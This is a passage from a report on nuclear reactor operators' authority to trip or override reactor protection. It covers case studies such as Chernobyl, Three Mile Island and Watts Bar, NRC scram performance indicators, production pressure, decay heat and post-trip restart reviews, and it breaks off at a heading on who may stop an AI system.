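| Blocked the emergency cooling system | Yes, with the chief engineer's authorisation, which he had given | None on the accident, but leaving it blocked for about 11 hours at half power showed a poor attitude to safety |
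| Blocked the trip that acts when both turbines stop | Yes, normal procedures required it at low power | The trip would probably not have saved the reactor |
| Left the low-water trip on the steam drums at its lower setting | Disabling it would have been allowed, though not resetting it broke a minor rule | None, since the lower setting still gave protection |
| Ran with too few rods in the core | No, the minimum was the equivalent of 15 rods | Serious: it strengthened the effect of steam and left the rods where a scram could do harm |
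| Ran the test at 200 megawatts | No plant rule forbade it, but the test programme called for 700 | Serious: it made the reactor highly unstable |

In 1986 investigators treated blocking the turbine trip at Chernobyl as the fatal error. According to a later timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, blocking it probably delayed the accident by 39 seconds.

The 15-rod limit was the most important rule, but the crew was badly placed to keep it. A computer about 50 metres from the controls took 10 to 15 minutes each time to calculate the rod figure. The operators thought the limit was meant to help them balance power across a very large core, and nobody had taught them that a scram might not work if they broke the limit.

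The IAEA group still held that the operators had shown very poor judgement, especially in changing the test on the spot when the plant was far from the planned condition. Dyatlov rejected this in a reply in Nuclear Engineering International. He argued that the operating regulations allowed some of the conditions the group criticised, such as water entering the core close to boiling, and that such conditions were unavoidable in this reactor. He had an obvious personal interest in the question, but the group had already conceded several points about the rules.

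The operators at Chernobyl had a scram button, and the accounts do not mention anyone stopping them from using it, but it would have helped only if they had pressed it much earlier. The best moment was probably when power collapsed at 00:28, almost 56 minutes before they pressed it and before they pulled out more rods to counter the xenon. Even then a trip might not have been entirely safe, because the rod margin had already been below its limit for several hours the previous day. Stopping the test at that point would have looked like giving up, and the next chance to run it was about a year away.

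After the accident the Soviet authorities sped up the scram and put a display of the rod margin in the control room. They also introduced a limit and a two-key system to prevent staff from bypassing the emergency protection at power. The two-key system requires a second person to agree before anyone switches a protection off, but leaves the scram button as easy to press as before.

### Three Mile Island 2, 1979

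At Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979, the pumps that feed water to the steam generators stopped at about 4:00:36 a.m. The reactor tripped automatically eight seconds later, without an operator having to decide to trip it, and the chain reaction ended within another second. The core melted because the decay heat was not adequately removed.

A relief valve had opened to reduce pressure, as designed, but then stuck open and kept draining water from the reactor. A light on the panel indicated that the electric signal holding the valve open was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Pressure fell, and about two minutes into the accident the emergency pumps started automatically, injecting 1,000 gallons of water a minute.

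The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure. The level was rising because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into the tank, but the rise seemed to mean that the system had plenty of water. The crew's training had stressed the danger of filling the system completely, because that makes the pressure hard to control. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, an operator turned one off and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

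The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until the crew closed it off at 6:22. During that time there were several signs of a leak. The pipe below the valve was far hotter than the emergency procedure allowed, but the crew discounted this because small leaks had often made the pipe run hot. Water collected in the basement of the reactor building. More senior people arrived and were equally baffled. In a telephone conference at about six o'clock, a representative of the reactor's manufacturer asked whether the backup valve was shut. His question may have led someone to close it, although the witnesses disagree.

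The official inquiry, led by John Kemeny, found in its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* that the emergency pumps would have prevented the damage to the core, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left them alone. But the commission declined to call operator error the fundamental cause. It pointed to the things that had confused the operators, and noted that the NRC had focused mostly on large pipe breaks rather than small leaks like this one.

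The important switch here controlled the cooling pumps, and the operator could use it without persuading anyone. Requiring a supervisor's agreement would probably have changed nothing, because the supervisor had the same training and the same mistaken belief about the water level. Someone with different training, such as the shift technical advisor, a role created later, might have objected.

### What held the crews back

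The crews had four possible reasons for not stopping the reactor or for overriding its protection: they did not recognise the condition, did not know the rule, were unwilling to trip the reactor, or were under orders. Most of the events involve more than one reason, so the table gives the one that seems to have mattered most.

| Event | Time without a trip | Main reason | Would authority to trip without permission have helped? |
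|---|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1 | 11 minutes from the first odd readings | Did not recognise how far the fire had spread | Hardly, since the operator tripped on his own decision once he was worried enough |
| LaSalle 2 | About 2 minutes from the first core alarm | Unwilling to trip, with no clear instruction to do so | Perhaps slightly |
| Hanbit 1 | About 11 hours | Did not know the rule, by the company's account and the event report | No, the crew already had an explicit duty |
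| Chernobyl 4 | Almost 56 minutes from the collapse of power | Did not recognise the danger, and wanted to finish the test | Only if someone had used it well before the test |
| Three Mile Island 2 | None, the trip was automatic | Did not recognise the leak | No |

In three of the five events, the main problem was that people did not understand the state of their plant. An operator who sees no reason to trip the reactor will not trip it, even if he is free to do so. Better information would have helped: a phone call to the right number at Browns Ferry, a light showing the true position of the valve at Three Mile Island, and, at Chernobyl, a rod margin the crew could see and some training in what it meant.

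LaSalle and Hanbit are more useful for thinking about a duty, though their lessons differ somewhat. The LaSalle crew knew that the reactor was unstable but had no instruction to trip it. Their reluctance delayed the shutdown by about two minutes, which the standing order that the NRC imposed afterwards would have prevented. That is good evidence for a duty with a clear trigger. At Hanbit the trigger was already as clear as possible, since the plant's licence set a numerical limit and required immediate action if it was breached, yet the crew violated it for 11 hours. A duty has very little effect if the people at the controls have not learned it. The staff had also let an unlicensed person move the rods, so at the critical time part of the job was done by someone the regulator had never examined.

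Orders from above played little part in the five cases, and no one appears to have asked to trip the reactor and been refused. The clearest example of such an order is the grid dispatcher's refusal to let Chernobyl reduce power on 25 April, which delayed a planned shutdown rather than an emergency trip. The refusal did harm indirectly, by pushing the test into the night and leaving the reactor at half power for hours while xenon built up. At Hanbit, if the press account is right, outsiders made the company shut the reactor down.

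If the operators in these events were all free to trip the reactor, their failures are evidence that this freedom is not enough, but not that it is unnecessary. Finding out whether it is necessary would require comparable events at plants where operators had to ask permission first, and the five include none.

Freedom to trip the reactor and freedom to override its protection systems also had different consequences in these cases. Operators at four of the five plants did no damage by tripping too readily. Chernobyl was the major exception, because its control rods were faulty. At Three Mile Island, operators did enormous damage by turning off a system that was working. Any rule that gives operators more independence therefore has to specify which controls it covers. The American rules on emergency approvals already treat tripping and overriding separately, as did the Soviet two-key system.

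### How far five cases can be trusted

These five events are well documented because something went wrong, so they don't show how often operators trip too late. In the late 1990s, about a hundred American reactors had some 50 manual scrams a year in total. Most presumably went as they should and left little record beyond a short report. Without knowing how many were late, nobody can tell whether LaSalle was a rare lapse or a common one that the oscillation happened to expose.

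The evidence for why operators acted as they did is also weaker than the evidence for when they acted. A printer recorded the LaSalle trip to the second, but the evidence that the crew was reluctant to scram comes from interviews more than a week later. At Hanbit, the people who explained their actions faced a police investigation. The official account of Chernobyl changed so much in six years that several actions first called violations were later judged to have been permitted. Other findings in this section could also change if they were examined as closely. Three of the five plants were American, two of the events are from the 1970s, and the worst event involved a type of reactor with a defect that American plants did not share.

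The selection of cases probably also hides management pressure, the cause that matters most to operators' authority to trip a reactor without permission. If a manager talks a crew out of a trip and nothing then goes wrong, there is no accident and usually no inquiry. Such pressure shows up, if at all, in events that looked minor at the time, such as those at the American plants Watts Bar and Clinton.

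## Pressure to keep running, and the rules meant to resist it

When a crew trips the reactor, the plant immediately stops earning money, the company has to report the trip, and managers and inspectors review what everyone did. If the crew keeps the reactor running and the trouble passes, usually none of this happens. American operators don't need anyone's permission for an emergency trip, but this difference gives them and their managers a standing reason to wait.

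### What a trip costs

A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a day. At an assumed wholesale price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a day's shutdown loses the company $960,000 in revenue. The company saves little during a shutdown, because it still pays its staff and its debts, and fuel is a small part of its costs. Prices vary a lot by region and season, so the real loss could easily be half or double that.

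The plant also keeps losing revenue after the trip, until it returns to power. According to NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a trade site's tally of reports to the NRC, American reactors take about 11 days on average to get back to 95% power. At the same assumed price, the lost revenue is a little over $10 million. This overstates the cost of an operator's decision, because the average includes trips followed by long repairs, and a broken pump might have shut the plant down anyway. Tripping a healthy reactor by mistake probably loses a few days of output.

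Unplanned scrams also create paperwork. Under a federal rule quoted in the NRC's *Changes to the Unplanned Scram and Unplanned Scram with Loss of Normal* (2000), a company must report any event that sets off the protection system while the reactor is critical, unless the trip was a planned part of a test or of normal operation. NRC staff read each of these reports when they compile the agency's scram figures, according to the NRC's *Scrams Dashboard*. Every unplanned scram also leads to at least a follow-up inspection, according to Riti's *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (2026), written for the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the American industry's trade body.

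### How the NRC counts trips

Since April 2000 the NRC has judged plants partly by inspecting them and partly by performance indicators, which are figures that companies supply voluntarily (all of them do). One indicator is the rate of unplanned scrams, manual and automatic together:

rate = unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 ÷ hours critical in those quarters

The 7,000 hours represent a year in which the reactor runs about 80% of the time. In the December 2024 edition of its inspection manual, the NRC classes a rate above 3.0 as white, above 6.0 as yellow and above 25.0 as red. A rate of 3.0 or lower is green, and the company deals with its own problems. A white rating may bring closer oversight, and a yellow one obliges the NRC to act.

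Suppose one reactor was critical for 8,000 hours over the four quarters and another, after a long outage, for only 4,000.

| Unplanned scrams | Rate at 8,000 hours | Rate at 4,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 (green) | 1.75 (green) |
| 2 | 1.75 (green) | 3.5 (white) |
| 3 | 2.63 (green) | 5.25 (white) |
| 4 | 3.5 (white) | 7.0 (yellow) |

The NRC doesn't calculate a scram rate for a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours. At exactly 2,400 hours, one scram gives a rate of 2.92, which is just within the green band, so a single scram can't turn the indicator white.

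The yellow and red limits come from risk models and mark roughly the scram rates that would raise the yearly chance of core damage by 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, respectively. The white limit is based instead on the industry's past figures. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2020) describes how the agency chose a value that left about 95% of plants in green. A white rating therefore means that a plant trips unusually often, not necessarily that it is dangerous.

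Most crews are far below the limit. American plants had 92 scrams in 2000, or a little under one per reactor. If scrams came at random at that rate, a reactor running 8,000 hours would have four or more in about 1.4% of years. The pressure from the indicator is strongest at a reactor that has already had three scrams in a year. But such a reactor probably has real problems, so its operators have less reason to assume that an odd reading is harmless.

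### The argument over manual trips

On 13 March 2000, less than three weeks before the new system began, NEI asked the NRC to stop counting manual scrams because it feared the count would discourage operators from tripping the reactor. In the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2000), Chairman Richard Meserve noted that NEI's representative had not raised the matter at a public meeting a few days earlier, and that the companies and others who developed the indicator had not thought the effect important. He kept manual scrams in the count and asked for a quick review. Commissioner Diaz was more sympathetic and wanted the staff to look at why an operator had tripped the reactor rather than merely count the trip.

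The staff took the concern seriously. Spector (2000) attached a draft charter for a task force to his record of an April meeting, *Reactor Oversight Process Initial Implementation Public Meeting*. The charter included a warning that the indicator could inhibit operators who wanted to avoid crossing a threshold. In May, the heads of NEI, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the World Association of Nuclear Operators wrote jointly to Meserve about manual scrams, according to the NRC's acknowledgement. Operating companies check one another's safety through the latter two bodies.

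Counting scrams can discourage a manual scram only when the operator thinks the plant might recover without one. Automatic scrams count as much as manual ones, so an operator who expects an automatic scram gains nothing by waiting for it. The LaSalle crew was in the first position in 1988, when operators thought the plant might recover, and operators depend most on their own judgement in such cases.

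Exempting manual scrams would have let a company keep a clean record by having its crews trip the reactor just before each automatic trip. The earlier trips might even have improved safety, but the NRC would not have seen the faults behind them. Manual scrams were also too common to ignore. They made up 67 of the 178 scrams at power in 1998 and 1999 (38%) in Spector's record, and the NRC's 2003 review implies a higher share, about half.

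For six months from October 2000, the NRC tested a replacement indicator at 21 reactors whose owners had volunteered. It counted any unplanned shutdown from critical completed within 15 minutes, whether the crew used the rods, boron or the trip breakers. The NRC left the word "scram" out of the new name, but a manual scram in response to a fault still counted.

The NRC's *Results of the Pilot Test of the Proposed Changes to the Unplanned* (2002) reported that the plants had counted the same eight scrams under both definitions. Staff then reviewed the 92 scrams of 2000 and found 13 that the replacement indicator would probably have missed. A simple clarification would have caught six of them, but nobody could find one that caught the other seven. The NRC also concluded that the replacement did nothing about operators' reluctance and might make unintended effects more likely. One plausible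 reason is its 15-minute limit, since a company could avoid having a shutdown counted by taking 16 minutes to complete it. The NRC kept the old indicator, which still counts manual scrams.

That was a reasonable decision on the indicator's accuracy, but the trial could hardly have tested the original fear. The NRC kept assessing the volunteer plants by the old indicator throughout the trial, so their operators had the same reason to hesitate as before. A count of scrams also leaves out any that operators decided against.

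The later record is slightly reassuring. According to NukeWorker's tally, operators have started about 40% of American scrams since 2011, which is close to the 38% in 1998 and 1999. If counting scrams had made many operators afraid to start them, their share would probably have fallen. But the share also depends on how many automatic trips occur, so this is weak evidence.

Companies care about single entries in the scram count. The industry's rules for counting, NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2009), written with NRC staff, left out manual scrams at or below 35% power that formed part of a normal operating procedure. In 2024 NEI was asking for clearer rules on manual scrams that end a normal shutdown. *Archived FAQs* (2007), a collection of disputed cases, includes one in which a dropped rod had already stopped the chain reaction and the crew tripped the reactor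 to insert the remaining rods. The utility, PSEG, called the trip a conservative way of doing what the procedure required, and argued that it shouldn't count because the reactor was no longer critical. PSEG had a fair case under the definition, but a company that disputes whether one trip counts may also question its operators about the next one.

### Watts Bar, 2015

At Watts Bar in Tennessee, a plant owned by the federal utility Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the pressure came from a schedule. On the night of 10 November 2015, Unit 1 was starting up after a maintenance outage. The reactor was not yet critical, so the crew had to decide whether to keep heating the plant, not whether to scram.

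Water expands as it warms, so a crew heating a reactor has to drain some of it through a line called letdown to keep the level in the pressuriser tank from rising. The normal letdown line was out of service because technicians were still repairing a valve. The crew could instead use a backup line, called excess letdown, or a line through the residual heat removal system, which cools the reactor when it is shut down. But the start-up procedure required them to put that system on standby for emergency cooling once the coolant passed 200 °F, which would leave only excess letdown.

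The NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2020) gives the fullest account of what followed. Staff in the outage centre urged the control room to keep to the schedule rather than wait for the repair. The operators were worried about continuing on excess letdown alone and discussed this with the outage centre. The shift manager then told them to go ahead.

The pressuriser level rose from about 45% to 79% in an hour and twenty minutes, and the crew could not stop it. At that rate the pressuriser would have been full in roughly another 50 minutes, the condition the Three Mile Island operators had feared. Before the high-level alarm sounded, the operators reopened the line through the residual heat removal system without first starting its pump, which their procedure required. The level came down. Technicians finished the valve repair later that day, and the start-up went on normally.

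The crew wrote nothing in the log about heating the plant without normal letdown, losing control of the level or recovering it. Staff did not enter the event in the plant's system for tracking problems until mid-December, after NRC inspectors had begun asking about it.

On 9 November a manager had also weakened a step in the start-up procedure. The crew previously had to heat the coolant to between 135 and 160 °F before moving on, but now they only had to begin heating it to that range. TVA treated this as a minor editorial change, which needs less review. On the night itself, someone marked one check on equipment restrictions "not applicable", and the shift manager initialled another to confirm that nothing prevented further heating, although the valve was still under repair.

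The law and the plant's own procedures left the decision to the control room. Staff from the outage centre got the decision the schedule required by persuading the shift manager, whose order the rest of the crew then followed. They did not have to touch a control or overrule anyone.

#### Fines and denials

The NRC spent more than four years on the case. In March 2020 it wrote to TVA about 12 apparent violations. Its preliminary view was that senior managers at the plant had fostered an environment that "placed production over safety". After hearing TVA's side in July, it dropped five of the 12, all of them about the accuracy of information that TVA had kept or supplied, and treated two others as lesser matters. The NRC's *Summary of Resolution of Apparent Violations* sets out what remained:

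| Violation | Wilful, in the NRC's view | Proposed fine |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the start-up procedure as an editorial change | Yes, by the manager | $300,000 |
| Missing log entries, and reopening letdown without starting the pump | Yes, by the unit supervisor and one operator respectively | $300,000 for the two |
| Incomplete and inaccurate answers to the NRC in December 2015 | Yes, by one employee | $303,471 |
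| Carrying on with the start-up when unsure | No | None |

The NRC (2020) announced the total of $903,471 that November. It also issued violations to two managers and a plant operator, and gave them and TVA 30 days to respond.

Of these violations, the decision to carry on was the most directly about resisting pressure, and it was the only one that brought no fine. But the NRC did cite two of the licensed operators on duty for breaching the terms of their personal licences. Its final summary blamed the control room operators for letting production override safety "with the knowledge of" the outage centre. A personal licence makes it easy to hold an operator responsible for giving in to pressure, but does much less about the people who applied it.

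TVA denied that any of its staff had committed deliberate misconduct, with one exception connected to the December interview. It accepted the violations over the procedure change, the two checks, the log and the letdown line, but argued that they had little safety significance and deserved milder treatment. It admitted that staff in the control room and the outage centre had not made sure that the shift ran the plant conservatively, but denied that this broke an enforceable rule.

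The rule, section 3.3 of TVA's own conduct-of-operations procedure, was headed "Conservative Decision Making" and told crews to "stop when unsure" and not to "allow production and cost to override safety". TVA called these general principles of behaviour, tied to an NRC policy statement on safety culture that the Commission had never meant to be enforceable. It said that treating them as requirements would be a "sea change".

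TVA had a point, because operators are nearly always a little unsure and the rule doesn't define how much doubt is too much. Companies may also write more modest ideals if they expect fines for falling short of them. The NRC still cited the violation. Its regulations require staff to follow written procedures in work that affects quality, and this was a written procedure. The operators at Watts Bar had also voiced their doubts before the heating continued, so it was clear at the time that the crew was unsure.

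### What resists the pressure

Watts Bar is a useful case because it already had most of the usual protections. The shift manager was in command and could have waited for the valve, and the operators spoke up. Under TVA's written policy on conservative decisions, crews were to accept a delay or lost output when they doubted that continuing was safe.

Putting the shift manager in command protects the crew from conflicting orders and keeps schedulers from going directly to a junior operator. But it also means outsiders have only one person to persuade. FitzPatrick's standing order avoided this for emergency shutdowns by giving the same instruction to four posts. At Watts Bar, the conservative decision policy gave the operators good grounds to object, but they still did what the shift manager told them.

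Limits on who may enter the control room mainly address distraction and crowding. The carpet boundary around the controls keeps a manager from standing over the operator, but the manager can still apply pressure through the schedule or by telephone.

Fixed triggers are probably the strongest defence where they are possible, since they leave less to argue about. The one the NRC imposed at LaSalle applies when both circulation pumps stop, and a manager can't plausibly ask a crew to reconsider whether that has happened. The Watts Bar procedure also contained fixed triggers, but the manager had reworded one of them, a temperature range, two days earlier. A trigger therefore protects the crew only if people who want the plant running can't easily change it.

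TVA's remedies were mostly training and examination. In January 2016 three senior managers, including the site vice president, orally examined every shift manager on conservative decisions and their authority to stop. Operators, outage centre staff and senior leaders also studied the event as a case, including how the outage centre and the control room should deal with each other. The examinations may have shown shift managers that their superiors would support a decision to stop. But the NRC's preliminary view in 2020 was that senior management had created the problem, so the senior managers giving the examinations may have needed the training at least as much as the shift managers did.

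In March 2016 the NRC sent TVA what it calls a chilling effect letter, because it had found a "chilled work environment" in the plant's operations department, meaning that people hesitated to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation. TVA did not tell the NRC that it was ready for the follow-up inspection until October 2019. In March 2020 the NRC found that TVA had made progress towards meeting the conditions for closing the matter.

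That is some evidence that a bad working environment can improve under several years of regulatory attention, but it doesn't show that crews will now refuse the next unreasonable schedule. The simulator crews who tripped the reactor early in the NRC's 2016 study had no outage centre asking them when the plant would be back online. A proper test would compare crews' decisions with and without such pressure, and the American record contains nothing close to such a test.

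Much also depends on whether anyone outside the company finds out. When the oversight system began in 2000, Commissioner McGaffigan reported that some resident inspectors, the NRC staff based at the plants, were concerned that watching the control room was no longer a separate part of the inspection programme. In March 2026 the Commission voted for a leaner system. With related changes, it cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, which cites 25 years of improving performance. The inspections that follow every unplanned scram would not have caught the Watts Bar episode, because there was no scram. The level also never reached the alarm, and the crew left the episode out of the log.

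## After the trip: removing heat and deciding to restart

A trip loses output and carries some safety risk, because the crew must then rely on pumps, valves and electricity to remove the decay heat. Tripping is still the right default, because a cooling failure is much less dangerous in a reactor making 1% of its usual heat than in one at full power. The rules on restarting also favour tripping, since one operator can stop a reactor but several people must be satisfied before it runs again.

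### How much heat remains

Engineers can estimate decay heat with a short formula. The version in Hokkaido University's *Borst-Wheeler関数による崩壊熱の予測精度* (2025), a technical note on the formula's accuracy, is

P/P₀ = 0.066 × [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

P₀ is the reactor's heat output before the trip, P is the decay heat, t is the time in seconds since the trip, and T is the time in seconds the reactor had been running. The first term in the brackets is for a reactor that had run forever. The second subtracts the decay heat that fission before startup would have contributed.

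For a reactor that has run for a year, T is about 31.5 million. One hour after the trip, the first term is 0.194 and the second is 0.032. The difference, multiplied by 0.066, is 0.0107, or about 1.1% of full power. The table applies the formula to a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, enough for roughly 1,000 megawatts of electricity.

| Time since trip | Share of full power | Decay heat |
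|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 192 MW |
| 1 minute | 2.7% | 81 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 MW |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 MW |
| 1 week | 0.25% | 8 MW |

Boiling away a kilogram of water takes about 2.26 megajoules, so 32 megawatts boils off about 50 tonnes an hour. A day after the trip, the rate is still more than 20 tonnes an hour.

The reactor produces far more heat while it is running than after a trip. The decay heat released in the first hour equals only about 50 seconds of full-power operation, and in the first day about nine minutes, which is why the simulator crews gained so much time by tripping early.

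According to Hokkaido University's note, the formula is accurate to within 20% of detailed calculations from one second to about 12 days after shutdown. Some published figures for the first hour are nearer 1.5% than 1.1%, a difference of more than 20%, so the table is only a rough guide. Some fragments also release neutrons late, which keeps a little fission going for the first few minutes, and the formula leaves this out.

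The length of the run before a trip has little effect on decay heat at first, but a large effect later. If a new reactor trips after only 2.65 days, the formula still gives 6.0% at one second, but a day after the trip the decay heat is about a third of the figure in the table. Short-lived fragments such as iodine-135 build up to a steady amount within days, while longer-lived material such as neptunium-239, with a half-life of 2.4 days, takes longer.

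### What has to work

At a pressurised-water plant, the crew first removes decay heat through the steam generators. Pumps supply them with feedwater, which boils, and the steam goes to the condenser, or into the air if the condenser is out of service. Once the temperature and pressure of the reactor's own water are low enough, the crew switches to the residual heat removal system, which pumps that water through heat exchangers. At a boiling-water plant, the steam comes straight from the reactor and goes to the condenser or the suppression pool until a similar system takes over.

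The heat must eventually leave the plant, usually into a river, a lake or the sea. The NRC's *Ultimate Heat Sink*, part of the plan that the agency's staff use to review plant designs, covers this water supply for both normal shutdowns and accidents.

Most of these systems need electricity, but a trip also stops the turbine and the plant's own generator. The plant then draws power from the grid. If the grid fails too, emergency diesel generators have to start.

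When an earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011, its three running reactors tripped automatically. The earthquake also cut off grid power, and the diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment. Decay heat was by then only about 1% of full power, but the crews could not keep removing it. The fuel in all three reactors melted, and a faster or better trip would not have prevented this.

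Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer, writes that in risk assessments the loss of decay heat removal is usually the most likely way for a plant to release radiation to the public. He describes newer designs that reduce dependence on pumps and diesel generators, for example by placing large pools of water high in the building so that gravity can feed them to the reactor. Features like these could help a plant qualify as a self-reliant plant under Part 53, whose safety case doesn't depend on anyone taking action.

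At existing plants, people still have to act. Two years after Three Mile Island, Corcoran, Porter and colleagues (1981) argued against focusing on that accident's sequence of events, because the next serious accident would be different. They proposed that operators work from a prioritized set of "safety functions", which are groups of actions that prevent the core from melting or limit a release of radiation. An operator who knows that heat must leave the core can act on that before finding out what went wrong. At Three Mile Island, the operators acted on a mistaken diagnosis and cut back the water the core needed.

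### The risk of an ordinary trip

Risk analysts measure the danger of a trip by its conditional core damage probability, the chance that the core is damaged given that the event has happened. Every year NRC staff review the event reports that companies must file and calculate this probability for the worrying ones. In NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event is a "significant" precursor to an accident if the probability is at least one in a thousand.

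Since 1988, the Accident Sequence Precursor programme has screened out "uncomplicated" trips, in which no safety equipment is lost, without calculating their individual risk, because that risk is relatively low in most cases. The programme's threshold is at least one in a million, but it is higher at plants where a lasting loss of both feedwater and the condenser would carry a greater risk than that. The screening therefore doesn't prove that every ordinary trip carries less than a one-in-a-million risk. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counted 165 event reports of all kinds for 2024. Staff screened out 141 and analysed 24 as possible precursors.

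Judging by the limits on the NRC's scram indicator, each extra scram adds roughly two to four in a million to the yearly chance of core damage. Going from about one scram a year to the yellow limit of six adds about 1 in 100,000, and going to the red limit of 25 adds about 1 in 10,000. The estimate covers complicated scrams as well as ordinary ones, and the limits are rounded, so a trip from a healthy plant is probably safer than this.

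Multiplying the risk of each kind of event by how often it happens gives its share of a plant's total risk. Idaho National Laboratory used this principle to build an index, which the NRC published as *Baseline Risk Index for Initiating Events*. The index weights general disturbances and losses of outside power separately, because a trip is much less dangerous when the grid is still available. It covers about 60% of the estimated core damage risk from internal events, meaning those that begin inside the plant or with its power supply. It excludes external events, such as the earthquake and tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi.

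Suppose a trip carries a four-in-a-million risk of core damage. On safety grounds alone, an operator should trip whenever carrying on would raise the chance of core damage by more than four in a million above what it is with the reactor running safely at power. Nobody can judge odds that small from a control panel, so in practice almost any serious doubt about the state of the reactor is enough, which is why "trip if in doubt" is a sound rule. The comparison is also easier than it looks, because a crew that carries on often ends up with a trip anyway, and then takes the same risk later with less water available.

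The rule has limits. A plant that tripped on every odd reading would use up its safety margin through repeated trips, and each trip relies on backup equipment that might fail. The argument for the rule also holds only if the trip works properly, which was not true of the control rods at Chernobyl.

### When lowering power is better

The IAEA recommends that operators facing unexpected or uncertain conditions be able to "reduce power or trip the reactor without fear of blame". If there isn't time to understand what is happening, they should put the plant in a "known safe condition", with power, temperature, pressure and flow steady at normal values and the core fully under control. A controlled reduction can sometimes do this more gently than a trip, because the main feedwater pumps and the condenser stay in use and the metal cools gradually. It also gives grid operators time to find other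 power.

The choice depends mostly on time. Salem's limit for a coolant pump's motor bearing is 175 °F. A bearing at 165 °F that warms by one degree an hour reaches that limit in ten hours, which is enough time for a six-hour orderly shutdown. If it warms by one degree a minute, the crew has ten minutes, and there is little point in starting a slow power reduction.

If the backup feedwater pumps are out of service, a trip could leave the plant needing them, so a crew with a slowly developing problem has good reason to keep the main pumps running while it reduces power.

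A slow reduction is the wrong choice when the reactor is not responding as expected, as at LaSalle in 1988 and Hanbit in 2019.

### Why restarting takes more people

A reactor operator can trip the reactor alone in an emergency, but nobody on shift should be able to restart it alone. The IAEA recommends restarting only after the cause of the trip is known and an independent check has shown that the plant is safe. A senior operations manager, a shift safety engineer or a shift technical advisor should make the check, with the shift supervisor's help. The supervisor should "never be given the authority" to restart without this check, even though the same guide gives the supervisor the plant manager's responsibilities at night.

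The difference exists because a mistaken restart brings back the chain reaction in a plant with an unknown fault, whereas a reactor tripped by mistake mainly needs cooling. Waiting for approval may also let damage grow before a trip, but before a restart it gives decay heat time to fall and costs mostly money.

The present form of review at American plants resulted from a breaker failure at Salem that went unnoticed on 22 February 1983. In *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), a letter to all reactor owners, the NRC wanted the causes of unscheduled shutdowns, and the response of safety equipment, "fully understood prior to plant restart". Companies operating reactors had 120 days to state under oath how far they already complied and what they planned to change. A company that didn't intend to comply had to give a safety reason.

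### The post-trip review

NRC staff then assembled guidelines from the best parts of the companies' answers. These appear in NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1*, its assessment of Salem's new procedure. With the IAEA's recommendation for the first check, the review goes as follows:

1. The control room crew follows an approved procedure to confirm that the plant has reacted as intended and is in a safe state.
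2. Staff preserve the physical evidence and collect the records, so that someone outside the review could assess the event independently.
3. The company names a team leader at shift supervisor level or above who holds, or has held, a senior operator's licence. The leader can call on any people and data the review needs. The second member is a shift technical advisor or an engineer trained to analyse sudden changes in a plant.
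4. The team works out the sequence of events and the root cause.
5. The team compares the plant's actual response with the response in its safety analysis, and where possible with earlier events of the same kind. It checks that the major safety systems worked within their limits.
6. The company corrects the immediate cause. The team also considers whether the event points to a wider problem, for example a fault that occurs much more often than expected.
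7. The leader and the advisor must both agree to recommend a restart. If either refuses, the plant stays shut until a review committee has examined the trip. The committee also makes its own assessment if the team cannot meet any of the earlier conditions.

A technical advisor, who has no authority over the crew, can therefore delay a restart that the plant's managers want. This power is weaker than the operator's authority to shut down the reactor, since the delay lasts only until the committee has met, and the guidelines don't require the committee to side with the objector. But the delay does mean that more people consider the objection.

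Under Salem's slightly different procedure, the senior shift supervisor wrote a report on the cause, the repairs and the performance of the protection system, and the operations manager had final authority to allow or refuse a restart. A separate support department reviewed every trip, and a committee reviewed those where the cause or the performance of specified equipment remained in doubt. The NRC accepted this arrangement.

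The new report would probably have revealed the 22 February failure, but only if the supervisor had read the computer printout rather than just seeing that the rods were in.

After an ordinary trip, the company makes the final decision to restart. After the two Salem failures, however, the NRC's commissioners themselves examined the events before they allowed a restart. The staff evaluation behind that decision, NRC (1983), covered the breakers, the operators' training and response, and the company's management, including how it had reviewed earlier trips.

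### What a mistaken trip costs

Suppose an operator trips a healthy reactor because of a faulty gauge. The plant takes on the small risk of a trip and must then start up again, which is a busy time. Both breaker failures at Salem and the episode at Watts Bar happened during start-ups. The review limits the harm, because technicians find and replace the gauge. The team also checks that the breakers, rods and backup pumps worked, so the mistaken trip serves as a test of the safety equipment under real conditions.

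Corcoran and colleagues listed four things that determine how an event turns out: what started it, the plant's design, the plant's condition beforehand, and what the operators did. A safety analysis is reliable only if all four match its assumptions. The review checks the plant's condition before the next run, so that a mistaken trip is less likely to make a later event worse.

None of this recovers the lost output, and the review may add to the loss. At the price assumed earlier for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, every hour of checking costs about $40,000. A company can't skip the review by declaring the trip unnecessary, because it needs the review to find that out. The review should be short when the cause is obvious, such as a technician knocking a switch. If the operator tripped the reactor on a vague suspicion, showing that nothing was wrong may take much longer, so the trips that rest most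 on judgement can also cost the most when they turn out to be unnecessary.

The review partly protects the operator's decision from reversal, since a manager can't simply order the reactor back on. But if the reactor was healthy, the root cause may be the operator's own judgement, and colleagues will read that in a written report. Whether operators can trip the reactor "without fear of blame", as the IAEA recommends, then depends on what the company does with the finding.

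## Who may stop an AI system under present law

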